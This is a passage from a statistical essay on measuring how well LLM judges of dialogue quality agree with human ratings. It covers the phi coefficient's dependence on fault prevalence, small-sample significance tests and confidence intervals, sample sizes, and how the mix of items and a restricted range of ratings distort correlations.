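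On a plot with false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical, judges with the same J lie on a straight line parallel to the diagonal. Judges with the same phi lie on an ellipse whose shape depends on the fault share, according to *Never mind the metrics* (2022), a paper on visualising such measures. All these ellipses pass through the corner where a judge flags nothing and the corner where it flags everything.

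The ellipses are close together near those corners, so a small change in the judge's answers can move the judge across many of them. On the left edge of the plot, where there are no false alarms, phi rises from 0 to 0.27 within the lowest twelfth (own calculation, for a fault share of 0.12). GPT-3.5 was at the top of that stretch.

A developer may think that missing one incoherent dialogue is as bad as five false alarms, or fifty, but phi can't be adjusted to reflect that judgement. Ferrer prefers to give each kind of error an explicit penalty and average the penalties, which shows how much each kind counts.

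### What happens when faults become rarer?

Phi also changes when the judge stays the same and only the dataset changes. Suppose Judge A always flags 80% of faulty dialogues and 10% of sound ones, while Judge B flags 50% of faulty dialogues and never a sound one. Their J values are 0.7 and 0.5 on any dataset, but their phi values depend on the fault share (own calculation):

| Fault share | Phi, Judge A | Precision, Judge A | Phi, Judge B |
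|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

Judge A's phi falls from 0.70 on a balanced dataset to 0.23 when 1% of dialogues are faulty, even though its error rates stay the same. As faults become rarer, the human labels vary less, which shrinks the numerator of the formula. The denominator shrinks much less because Judge A still flags about 10% of the sound dialogues, which now make up almost the whole dataset. Once faults are rare enough, phi is roughly proportional to the square root of the fault share, so cutting that share to a quarter roughly halves phi.

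Judge B's phi instead rises as the fault share falls. Judge B flags only faulty dialogues, so its flag rate falls too, and its phi approaches the square root of its recall, 0.71. Judge A has the higher phi when half of the dialogues are faulty, Judge B has the higher phi when 12% are, and the two are equal at about 21%. Adding coherent dialogues to a test set can therefore change which judge ranks higher, even if neither judge behaves any differently.

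*Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) plots phi against the fault share for fixed error rates. The curve is shaped like an umbrella. It drops sharply at both ends, towards 0 unless one of the error rates is exactly 0 or 1. Judge B has no false alarms, so its phi does not fall towards 0 when faults are rare.

### Comparing correlations from different datasets

A phi of 0.59 on one dataset and 0.70 on another may come from the same judge with the same error rates. The better judge can even have the lower phi. In an example by Chicco and colleagues, two publications each test one classifier. Classifier A gets 70% of each class right on a balanced dataset, and its phi is 0.4. Classifier B gets 80% of each class right on a dataset with 5% positives, and its phi is 0.3. A reader who compared the two numbers would choose A, although B has the higher phi whenever both run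 on the same dataset.

Guesné and colleagues, who work on models that predict the effects of chemicals, give an invented example in which both error rates improve but phi falls. When their model skips chemicals unlike those in its training data, its recall rises from 0.68 to 0.71 and its false-alarm rate falls from 0.15 to 0.11. But the share of positives among the remaining chemicals rises from 0.60 to 0.90, and phi drops from 0.520 to 0.377.

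Dialogue benchmarks run the same risk because their designers partly decide the fault share. MEDAL, for example, chose dialogues for an even spread of problems. If a benchmark did the same and its fault share rose from 12% to 50% as a result, Judge A's phi would rise from 0.59 to 0.70 even though the judge had not improved. This assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, but they may change if the chosen dialogues are easier or harder to judge.

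Phi depends on the class ratio, here the share of faulty dialogues, although many descriptions call it robust to imbalance. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for medical imaging, describes it this way and lists precision, accuracy and the F1 score, but not phi, as measures that depend on prevalence. Even strong supporters of phi acknowledge the dependence. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* states that phi is not independent of the class ratio, and Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, list the dependence as a drawback that hinders comparisons across datasets.

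Phi can fairly be called "robust" in a narrower sense, because a judge cannot score well on it simply by going along with the majority label. A judge that passes every SODA dialogue has an accuracy of 0.88, while one that flags dialogues at random has an expected phi of about 0. This robustness does not make phi values comparable between datasets.

The fall in phi when faults are rare can also be a useful warning. Chicco and colleagues consider a medical test with a recall of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, used where one person in a thousand is ill. Its J is 0.94 but its phi is only 0.136, because just 2% of the people who test positive are ill. A clinic that treated everyone who tested positive would mostly treat healthy people. The warning is relevant only if faults are as common in the dataset as they are where people will use the test. Chicco and colleagues note that in medical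 studies the share is often arbitrary, since it depends on how many healthy people the researchers recruited.

If a paper reports recall and the false-alarm rate, a reader can use the formula to calculate the expected phi at any fault share. Phi alone is not enough for this. On a balanced dataset, Judge A and a judge with a recall of 0.66 and no false alarms both score 0.70, but at a fault share of 0.01 Judge A would score 0.23 and the other judge 0.81 (own calculation).

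Guesné and colleagues suggest always converting phi to a fault share of one half, which gives

balanced φ = J / √( 1 − (R − (1 − F))² )

In their chemical example, balanced phi rises from 0.538 to 0.610, as it should. It makes datasets easier to compare, but judges that flag few dialogues still have an advantage. For the two SODA judges, balanced phi is 0.209 for GPT-3.5 and 0.197 for GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 would still rank higher (own calculation).

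### The highest phi a judge can reach

Flagging few dialogues raises phi for a given J, but it also limits how high J can go. If 12 dialogues are faulty, a judge that flags only one can find at most one of them. The fault share and the flag rate therefore set a maximum for phi.

If the judge flags no more dialogues than are faulty, the best it can do is to have every flag correct. The share of hits is then q, and the formula for phi gives

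φmax = √( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) )

If the judge flags more dialogues than are faulty, the best it can do is to miss none, and p and q change places in the formula. Only a judge that flags exactly as many dialogues as the humans can reach 1. With 12 faulty dialogues out of 100, the ceilings are (own calculation):

| Dialogues flagged | Best possible result | Highest phi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hit, no false alarms | 0.27 |
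| 3 | 3 hits, no false alarms | 0.48 |
| 6 | 6 hits, no false alarms | 0.68 |
| 12 | 12 hits, no false alarms | 1.00 |
| 25 | 12 hits, 13 false alarms | 0.64 |
| 38 | 12 hits, 26 false alarms | 0.47 |
| 50 | 12 hits, 38 false alarms | 0.37 |

GPT-3.5 flagged one dialogue and reached a phi of 0.272, the highest possible with one flag. GPT-4 flagged six and reached 0.166, where the ceiling was 0.684. Flagging too few dialogues lowers the ceiling, but only mildly. When both faults and flags are rare, the ceiling is close to the square root of q/p, the ratio of flagged to faulty dialogues, so a judge that flags a quarter as many dialogues as it should can still reach about 0.5.

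The ceiling on phi affects other fields too. Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, reanalysed observations of cars overtaking a cyclist who wore a helmet for 48.8% of the passes. In 4.7% of all passes, the car came closer than a metre. Even if every close pass had happened while the helmet was on, phi would have been only 0.23 (own calculation). Phi can reach 1 only if the two percentages are equal, which Olivier and Bell consider highly unlikely in practice.

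### Does dividing by the ceiling help?

Dividing phi by its ceiling makes the best possible result always count as 1. The idea comes from psychological testing. If 90% of students answer one exam question correctly and 30% answer another correctly, the two sets of answers cannot correlate perfectly, even if both questions measure the same skill. Researchers have discussed this problem since at least the 1940s, and Cureton (1959), in *Note on φ/φmax*, gave formulas for a related statistic that can always reach both 1 and −1. Olivier and Bell describe the ratio of phi to its ceiling as the share of the attainable correlation, and relay a warning against using it when the two totals are far apart.

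For the SODA judges, the division makes the scores more misleading. GPT-3.5 gets a perfect score, 0.272/0.272 = 1, although it found only one in twelve of the incoherent dialogues. GPT-4 gets 0.166/0.684 = 0.24 (own calculation).

The algebra shows why. For a judge that flags no more dialogues than are faulty, dividing one formula by the other leaves

φ / φmax = (precision − p) / (1 − p)

For a judge that flags fewer dialogues than are faulty, the ratio does not depend on recall. It measures only how far the precision exceeds that of random flagging, so it is 1 for any judge whose flags are all correct. For a judge that flags more dialogues than are faulty, the ratio becomes (R − q)/(1 − q), which is 1 for any judge that misses nothing, even if half of its flags are wrong. The cautious judge with 3 hits and the sweeping judge with 26 false alarms would therefore both score 1.

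Phi, Cohen's kappa and J all give the same value once each is divided by its own maximum, so switching between them does not help. With the row and column totals fixed, all three increase linearly with the number of hits, so they belong to one family of coefficients. Warrens, in *On Association Coefficients, Correction for Chance, and Correction for Maximum Value*, proves that the coefficients in such a family become identical when corrected for both chance and the maximum. For GPT-4, the shared value is 0.24 (own calculation).

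The correction makes more sense for exam questions than for judges. A psychologist who wants to know whether two questions measure the same skill can reasonably remove the effect of their difficulty. But a judge's flag rate is part of its performance, and a test should detect that GPT-3.5 flagged only one dialogue when 12 were incoherent. The ceiling can still help to diagnose a low phi, because it helps distinguish GPT-3.5, whose flags were correct but too few, from GPT-4, whose flags were mostly wrong. Precision and recall show the same difference more directly.

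Olivier and Bell recommend the odds ratio instead, which has no upper limit. It equals hits times correct passes, divided by false alarms times misses. GPT-4's odds ratio is (2 × 84)/(4 × 10) = 4.2. GPT-3.5 had no false alarms, so its odds ratio is infinite (own calculation).

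## How far can a correlation from a small dataset be trusted?

The formulas for phi treat a judge's recall and false-alarm rate as known, but researchers have to estimate both from labelled dialogues, and only the faulty ones count towards recall. In the SODA experiment, 12 of the 100 dialogues are incoherent, so the estimate of recall depends on those 12 alone. Adding thousands of coherent dialogues would not make it more precise.

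### One label can reverse the ranking

GPT-3.5's correlation depends on a single flag, and the order of the two judges is just as fragile. It can change even if both give the same answers. Suppose the majority of the annotators had called one of GPT-4's four false alarms incoherent. There would then be 13 incoherent dialogues, and GPT-4 would have three hits and three false alarms (own calculation):

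GPT-4: φ = (3 × 84 − 3 × 10) / √(13 × 87 × 6 × 94) ≈ 0.278

GPT-3.5: φ = (1 × 87 − 0 × 12) / √(13 × 87 × 1 × 99) ≈ 0.260

GPT-4 would also have had the higher correlation if the annotators had called the one dialogue GPT-3.5 flagged coherent. GPT-3.5's correlation would have been −0.035, and GPT-4's would have been 0.180 or 0.046, depending on whether GPT-4 had flagged that dialogue too (own calculation). A different label on any one of these five dialogues would therefore have reversed the order. Three people voted on each dialogue, so wherever the vote was two to one, one person in the majority could have reversed the order by voting differently.

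### Could random flags have done as well?

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the judge's answers had nothing to do with the human labels. Mendonça and colleagues mark which of their correlations have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The standard test for a correlation converts it into a t-statistic:

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

The t statistic is 2.80 for GPT-3.5 (p ≈ 0.006) and 1.66 for GPT-4 (p ≈ 0.10) (own calculation). This test gives strong evidence that GPT-3.5 can detect incoherence but little evidence that GPT-4 can.

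But a program that flagged one dialogue at random would pick an incoherent one 12% of the time, and whenever it did, its correlation would equal GPT-3.5's. The p-value should therefore be 0.12, about twenty times what the t-test gives.

Fisher's exact test gets this right because it counts the possible outcomes directly. It keeps the number of flags and the number of incoherent dialogues fixed, and calculates how often random flags would do at least as well as the judge. GPT-4 flagged six dialogues, and six random flags would produce these results (own calculation):

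| Hits among six random flags | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.455 |
| 1 | 0.394 |
| 2 | 0.129 |
| 3 or more | 0.022 |

GPT-4 had two hits, so its p-value is 0.129 + 0.022, or about 0.15. Neither judge did clearly better than chance.

Fisher's test is often considered too strict for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, a paper on error bars for tests of language models, found that intervals based on it were wider than necessary. The less strict mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result. It gives p-values of 0.06 for GPT-3.5 and 0.09 for GPT-4 (own calculation), both still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

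A high p-value does not show that a judge is bad. A judge that flags only one of these dialogues cannot get a p-value below 0.12 on Fisher's test, even if that flag is correct. Two flags, both correct, would have given 0.013. If three of GPT-4's six flags had been correct, its p-value would have been 0.022 (own calculation).

### Why the t-test fails on such a table

If a judge flags one dialogue at random, its correlation has a 12% chance of being 0.272 and an 88% chance of being −0.037. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.10 (own calculation).

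The t-test assumes nearly the same average and standard deviation, but it also assumes that the possible correlations form a smooth bell-shaped curve, on which a value 2.7 standard deviations above the average is very rare. Here such a value occurs 12% of the time, because all the possible positive correlations are equal.

A larger dataset does not solve the problem if the judge still flags almost nothing. Suppose 120 of 1,000 dialogues are incoherent and the judge flags just one dialogue, correctly. Its correlation with the human ratings would be only 0.086, but the t-test would give a p-value of about 0.007, although a random flag would be correct 12% of the time (own calculation). The t-test is reasonable only when there are enough faults and flags for the number of correct flags to vary fairly smoothly.

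The chi-squared test, also common for such tables, has the same weakness. For GPT-3.5, it gives a p-value of 0.0065 (own calculation). But as a rule of thumb, the test is used only when at least five items are expected in each cell by chance, and here only 0.12 hits are expected.

### What range of error rates fits the counts?

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for a rate. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a method designed for proportions, and it gives these ranges for the two judges (own calculation):

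| Rate | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 of 12: 1% to 35% | 2 of 12: 5% to 45% |
| False-alarm rate | 0 of 88: 0% to 4% | 4 of 88: 2% to 11% |
| Precision | 1 of 1: 21% to 100% | 2 of 6: 10% to 70% |

The intervals for recall overlap almost completely, so the experiment cannot show which judge finds more of the incoherent dialogues. It does show that neither judge finds most of them. The false-alarm rates are much more precise because they come from 88 dialogues.

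The textbook 95% confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For GPT-3.5's recall this gives −7% to 24%, which includes impossible values. For its false-alarm rate, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 88 dialogues are enough to prove GPT-3.5 never raises a false alarm (own calculation). Bowyer and colleagues show both failures on a real benchmark with 20 questions.

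They also simulated 80,000 datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, with known true rates. Even with 100 items, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones did much better. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't give an exact size at which the textbook method becomes safe, and they warn that a large benchmark made up of small subtasks needs a separate check for each one. The same caution applies to a large dialogue dataset with few faults.

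### Intervals for the correlation itself

The usual confidence interval for a correlation uses Fisher's z-transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1, and assumes that the transformed correlation has a variance of 1/(n − 3). This variance is correct if both sets of ratings follow a normal distribution, but yes/no labels don't.

Itaya and colleagues tested the usual 95% confidence interval for phi by simulating a million datasets for each of several settings. With 10% of the items positive, the interval contained the true phi about 89% of the time when that value was 0.4, but only 58% of the time when it was 0.8. These figures hardly improved even with 10,000 items, because the interval's formula gives the wrong variance at every sample size.

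Their alternative keeps the transformation but calculates the variance from the four cells of the table. With 100 items, its intervals contained the true value between 94% and 96% of the time in the same settings. For the SODA judges, the two methods give (own calculation):

| Judge | Phi | Usual interval | Interval from the four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.272 | 0.08 to 0.44 | 0.00 to 0.51 |
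| GPT-4 | 0.166 | −0.03 to 0.35 | −0.12 to 0.43 |

Even the wider interval for GPT-3.5 understates the uncertainty. The method estimates the chance of a false alarm from the data, and because GPT-3.5 had none, it sets that chance to zero. *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification* (2025), which extends this method to more than two classes, also reports that its intervals become less reliable in small, imbalanced samples.

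Many researchers use the bootstrap instead. They draw a new dataset at random from the old one, allowing repeats, recalculate the correlation, and do this thousands of times. But the one dialogue GPT-3.5 flagged would be missing from 37% of these datasets, leaving the correlation undefined. In the rest, the correlation would always be positive, because GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms in the original data (own calculation).

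In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) advises against using bootstrap intervals for datasets of fewer than 100 items. In simulations that compared two systems on the same yes/no items, no bootstrap method reached its nominal coverage, even with 100 items.

Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that can handle phi and allows for outcomes that have not yet occurred in the data. It adds one to each of the four cells, draws thousands of plausible tables based on the resulting counts, and calculates phi for each. With so few hits, these additions alone would change GPT-3.5's correlation from 0.272 to 0.269 and GPT-4's from 0.166 to 0.203, narrowing the gap between them by more than a third (own calculation).

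### What summarization research found

Researchers who test automatic metrics for summaries have studied this uncertainty for longer. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) examined how well metrics rank summarization systems. In one of their datasets, 16 systems summarized 100 news articles. For ROUGE-2, a metric that counts shared word pairs, the 95% interval for the correlation with human rankings ran from −0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE-2 could therefore be putting between 9% and 54% of system pairs in the wrong order.

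That dataset has 1,600 summaries, but the correlation compares only 16 systems. On another dataset, with 58 systems, the interval was narrower (0.49 to 0.74). The number of systems limits the correlation's precision, much as the number of faulty dialogues does in the SODA experiment. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) also found wide intervals that narrowed as the sample grew.

Deutsch and colleagues recommend a bootstrap that resamples both systems and articles. They checked it by calculating a confidence interval from half of the systems and articles and seeing whether it contained the correlation from the other half. It did between 82% and 98% of the time. This was better than the alternatives, though the data were averages of many scores rather than a handful of flags.

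### Comparing two judges on the same dialogues

Two judges may differ in quality even if their confidence intervals overlap. If both grade the same dialogues, testing the difference between their correlations directly is more sensitive than comparing intervals. Deutsch and colleagues favour a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two judges' scores at random and counts how often the resulting gap between their correlations is at least as large as the observed gap. In their simulation, this test detected a better metric more often than the bootstrap did, while Williams' test, popular in machine translation, almost never detected one.

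Swapping has no effect on dialogues where the judges agree. GPT-3.5 flagged one dialogue. If GPT-4 flagged it too, the two judges disagreed on only five dialogues; if it did not, they disagreed on seven. The p-value over all possible swaps is 0.75 in the first case and 0.81 in the second (own calculation). A gap as large as the published one would therefore be common even if the two judges were interchangeable.

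GPT-4's additional false alarms are slightly better evidence of a real difference. For yes/no data, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which also uses only the items on which two systems disagree. GPT-4 raised four false alarms that GPT-3.5 did not, and GPT-3.5 raised none of its own, which gives a p-value of 0.06 (own calculation).

Researchers need each judge's answers on each item to make such comparisons. Itaya and colleagues wanted to check a published claim about programs that find enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase gene activity. The original paper gave only overall rates for 200 enhancers and 200 other sequences, so they had to try different assumptions about how much the programs' errors overlapped. Under every assumption, the interval for the difference in phi between the new program and an older one, EnhancerPred, included zero.

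### How many faulty dialogues are enough?

Medical researchers have a standard formula for planning such tests. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, which turns the formula into a chart, attributes it to Buderer. To estimate a recall of R to within ±L, with 95% confidence, a study needs

n = 1.96² × R(1 − R) / (L² × p)

items, where p is the fault share. Everything except p determines how many faulty items the study needs. Dividing by p then gives the number of items researchers must collect to find that many. For a judge with an expected recall of 80%, the totals are roughly as follows (own calculation):

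| Fault share | Dialogues for ±10 points | Dialogues for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 490 |
| 12% | 510 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 1,200 | 4,900 |
| 1% | 6,100 | 25,000 |

For the false-alarm rate, the formula divides by 1 − p instead. At a fault share of 12%, about 80 dialogues are enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 5% to within five percentage points (own calculation). A test with 100 dialogues can therefore measure the false-alarm rate reasonably well, but it measures the miss rate very poorly.

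Guidance for medical tests makes the same adjustment. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* gives sample sizes for tests that detect an inherited enzyme deficiency. If the expected recall is 80%, estimating it with an interval ten points wide requires 264 people with the deficiency. That means testing 1,320 people where 20% have it, and 2,640 where 10% do.

Telling two weak judges apart takes a similar number. If the true recalls are 1/12 and 2/12, as observed for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, researchers would need about 240 faulty dialogues per judge, or about 2,000 dialogues at SODA's fault share, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both judges grade the same dialogues and the better one finds every fault the other finds, about 90 faulty dialogues would be enough, or roughly 770 dialogues in total (own calculation).

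People would have to read all of these dialogues to find the faults. Kim (2026, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*) notes that there is very little guidance on how much human review to keep, and proposes having the judge rate every item and people rate only a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of items on which the judge predicts human ratings poorly. Reading only the flagged dialogues would not be enough, because any faults the judge missed are in the dialogues it passed.

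A judge's ratings can also make a small human sample more informative. Prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo builds on, estimates the judge's bias from a random sample of human-labelled items and uses it to correct the judge's average over the full dataset. The gain depends on the square of the correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings. At a squared correlation of 0.4, adding the judge's ratings helps about as much as collecting 50% more human labels. Below 0.2, Arawjo considers the judge too poor to use. GPT-3.5's squared correlation was 0.07, so its ratings would help as much as at most 8% more labels (own calculation).

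Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and it requires at least 15 human labels to correct for a judge's bias. Under that minimum, 12 incoherent dialogues would be too few for calculating recall.

### Twelve dialogues and a correlation of 0.76

Small samples remain common in 2026. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, the study of simulated patients for medical training, six people rated 12 consultations, with two raters for each. GPT-4o-mini served as the judge. Its coherence scores had a statistically significant Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the average human rating, but the Spearman correlation of 0.45 was not significant.

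With 12 dialogues, the usual 95% confidence interval is 0.33 to 0.93 for the Pearson correlation and −0.20 to 0.82 for the Spearman (own calculation). Both intervals are approximate because the ratings are probably not normally distributed. The study also tested naturalness and fluency, and found no significant result for either. If the judge's ratings were unrelated to the human ratings, three independent tests would still have a 14% chance of producing at least one significant Pearson correlation (own calculation).

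One unusual dialogue could explain part of the gap between the two coefficients. Suppose human and judge ratings are unrelated across 11 dialogues, but the humans and the judge both rate a twelfth four standard deviations below the average of the others. The Pearson correlation would be 0.57, but the Spearman only about 0.23, because Spearman uses only ranks and the twelfth dialogue ranks last however low its ratings are (own calculation). The individual ratings would be needed to tell whether this happened in the French study.

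The human ratings are a bigger problem. The intraclass correlation, which measures how much the raters agreed, was −0.040 for coherence, so they agreed no more than chance would predict. In theory, a judge cannot correlate strongly with average human ratings that are almost pure noise. Either the measured agreement among the raters or the judge's measured correlation must be far from its true value, and with 12 dialogues both could be.

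The same study has better evidence for a different task. On 67 recorded consultations, it compared the judge with human evaluators on a checklist of what the student doctor should do. The Spearman correlation was 0.33, and 0.82 without the exercises that involved document analysis or someone other than a patient. The study describes its comparisons with human raters as preliminary.

### When the judge gives almost everyone full marks

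A hundred dialogues can also be too few if the judge's scores hardly vary. *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade short Japanese conversations in which a language model comforts a patient with a chronic illness. Gemini scored 100 conversations from each model from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, and three crowdworkers rated each conversation for comparison.

The judge gave OpenAI's o3-pro a perfect 5 for general empathy, harmlessness and sense of security in all 100 conversations. These constant scores made the correlation undefined, as with fluency in the SODA experiment, so She and colleagues had to leave the three qualities out of the correlation analysis. The human averages were 4.03, 4.21 and 3.87. People rated o3-pro slightly below DeepSeek's model on harmlessness and sense of security, while the judge rated it well above.

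On the other four qualities, the judge's averages for o3-pro were between 4.97 and 4.99, and its correlations with the human ratings were between −0.04 and 0.16. The highest correlation was for empathy with the patient's specific emotion, where the judge's average was 4.99. If the judge gave whole-number scores, it gave 99 fives and one four. The correlation then depends on a single item, as it did with GPT-3.5's one flag. It shows only that people rated the conversation that got the four about 1.6 standard deviations below average (own calculation).

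## Can a high correlation come from the mix of items and not from the judge?

For yes/no labels, the share of faulty dialogues affects a judge's correlation even if the judge's error rates stay the same. With graded scores, the mix of dialogues matters too. If a dataset contains both very bad and very good dialogues, a judge can reach a high correlation just by telling the two kinds apart, even if it cannot rank the dialogues within either kind.

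### A judge that recognises only the chatbot

Suppose people rate 100 dialogues from 1 to 5. Fifty come from weak chatbots and average 2, and fifty come from strong chatbots and average 4. Within each group, the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7. An AI judge can tell weak chatbots from strong ones but can't detect any other difference between dialogues. It gives each dialogue its group's average rating plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.7.

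The variances (squared standard deviations) determine the correlation. The group averages lie one point either side of the overall average of 3, which gives a variance of 1. The scatter within the groups adds 0.7² = 0.49, so the human ratings and the judge's scores both have a variance of 1.49. They share only the difference between the groups, so their covariance is 1 and

r = 1 / 1.49 ≈ 0.67

Within each group, the correlation is zero (own calculation). A developer who used this judge to find the strong chatbots' worst dialogues would do no better than by picking at random.

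More generally, the overall correlation is the sum of two parts:

r = √(B₁B₂) × r(between) + √((1 − B₁)(1 − B₂)) × r(within)

B₁ is the share of the variance in the human ratings that comes from differences between groups, and B₂ is the same share for the judge's scores. In the example, both are 1/1.49, or 0.67, so two thirds of the weight goes to telling the groups apart. Improving the judge's ranking within the groups has a limited effect (own calculation):

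| Correlation within each group | Overall correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.87 |

The choice of chatbots can affect the correlation more than the judge's skill does. The judge that recognises only the group would have a correlation of 0.34 with human ratings if the group averages were one point apart instead of two, and 0.82 if they were three points apart (own calculation).

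### What older dialogue benchmarks mixed together

Common test sets for dialogue judges combine sources of very different quality. In the FED dataset, Mehri and Eskenazi included 40 conversations with Google's neural chatbot Meena, 44 with an older chatbot, Mitsuku, and 40 between people. The survey by Mendonça and colleagues describes similar mixtures in other datasets. For each PersonaChat context in the USR data, three early neural networks and two people supplied the replies. The test data for the tenth DSTC included replies from eight systems and a human, plus an utterance chosen at random, so a judge could raise its correlation with human ratings by giving the random utterances low scores.

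An example from Mendonça and colleagues shows how much old and new chatbots can differ in quality. In a FED conversation, one speaker mentions chatting with clients on the internet, and the other asks what service they provide. GPT-4 rated Mitsuku's reply, "Is there only one?", 2 out of 5 overall. It gave Claude 3 Haiku's reply a 5 and Llama 3's a 4. A judge that can tell Mitsuku's reply is worse may still be unable to rank the other two.

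Researchers in information retrieval face the same problem. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that they often validate judges on systems that were state of the art when the test collection was built, then assume the judges will also recognise the best future systems. It recommends repeating the validation regularly with recent systems.

A varied dataset does not guarantee a high correlation. Lin and Chen report that Claude, using their LLM-EVAL prompt, had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.38 with human ratings on the two DSTC datasets that included random utterances.

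A judge that correlates highly with experts on a varied dataset may also be able to tell apart summaries by the same system. In Narayanan's data, differences between the 16 systems accounted for 26.5% of the variation in the experts' ratings and 39.5% of the variation in the largest judge's. Even if the judge had ranked the systems' averages perfectly, these differences would have contributed at most √(0.265 × 0.395), or 0.32, to its correlation of 0.55 with the experts. The other 0.23 or more must come from differences among summaries by the same system (own calculation). This check requires only the overall correlation and the two variance shares.

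### How a narrow range lowers a correlation

The opposite problem is called restriction of range. When all the items are similar in quality, even a good judge has a low correlation, because its errors are large compared with the differences it has to detect.

The standard formula assumes that the judge's score rises in a straight line with the human rating, plus random error. If the line has slope b, the human ratings have standard deviation s, and the errors have standard deviation e, then

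r² = b²s² / (b²s² + e²), which means r / √(1 − r²) = bs / e

Now keep the same judge but choose items whose human ratings have only u times the original spread. The slope and the errors stay the same, so the right-hand side shrinks by the factor u. Solving for the new correlation, r′, gives

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For a judge with a correlation of 0.71 on the original items, this predicts (own calculation):

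| Spread of human ratings, compared with the original | Predicted correlation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.71 |
| 75% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.24 |

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a study of business advice, attributes one weak result to restricted range. An AI judge and 16 human experts rated advice from 1 to 5. Both gave nearly top marks for how actionable the advice was, and their ratings of that quality had no statistically significant correlation. Across the whole study, most of the judge's scores were within one point of the human average. A judge's ratings can therefore be close to human ratings and still correlate weakly with them.

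Researchers can also widen the range when they choose items for people to rate. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges scored 2,500 samples of chatbot behaviour, and people rated 300 of them, chosen from the lower, middle and upper thirds of the judges' scores. The researchers warn that they widened the range deliberately, which tends to raise the agreement figures, and that the figures apply only to this subset. Even so, correlations on single samples ran from only 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness.

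### Could a narrower range explain the drop from FED to SODA?

LLM-EVAL's correlation with human ratings of overall quality fell from 0.71 on FED to 0.38 on SODA. The formula gives this drop if the SODA ratings had 41% of the spread of the FED ratings (own calculation). That is plausible because FED mixes Mitsuku conversations with human ones, while all the SODA dialogues come from the same source.

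The switch from Claude to GPT-4 probably doesn't explain the drop, because GPT-4 also did much better on FED than on SODA. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the FED dialogues with a different prompt and averaged its scores over five runs. The averaged scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.744 with the human ratings of overall quality. For the correlation to drop from 0.744 to 0.38, the spread would have to fall to 37% of its FED level (own calculation).

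These calculations show that a narrower range alone could explain the drop, but they don't prove that it was the cause. The formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and the size of its errors are the same at every level of quality. The SODA dialogues may break this assumption, because their contradictions are harder to notice than an irrelevant reply. The human ratings may also be noisier on SODA, where three people rated each dialogue instead of five. The formula is for Pearson correlations, whereas 0.71 and 0.38 are Spearman correlations.

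The formula fails in the pooled example. The spread within each group was 57% of the overall spread, so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.46 within a group (own calculation), but the true value was zero because the judge's scores depended only on the group. Correcting a low correlation for restricted range can therefore make a judge appear to have an ability it doesn't have. A direct test would compare the correlation within each source, for example among the Meena conversations alone.

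Range is also unlikely to explain every difference between datasets. With the same prompt and the same Claude model, Lin and Chen found a correlation of 0.714 on FED and only 0.165 on dialogues from the ninth DSTC. Range alone would explain this drop only if the spread in the DSTC dialogues were 16% of FED's (own calculation), so something else probably contributed.

### When the compared systems are close in ability

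Researchers often use a judge to rank whole systems, and then the mix of systems matters as much as the mix of dialogues. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) pointed out in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* that tests of a metric usually include systems of very different quality. In one dataset of 25 summarization systems, the ROUGE scores formed groups about five points apart, but new systems in published papers improved on earlier ones by an average of only 0.5 points.

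They therefore recalculated the correlation using only pairs of systems with similar scores. They used Kendall's τ, which, when there are no ties, is the share of pairs that the metric and the humans rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. When two systems differed by less than 0.5 ROUGE points, the metric's order had almost no relation to the human order.

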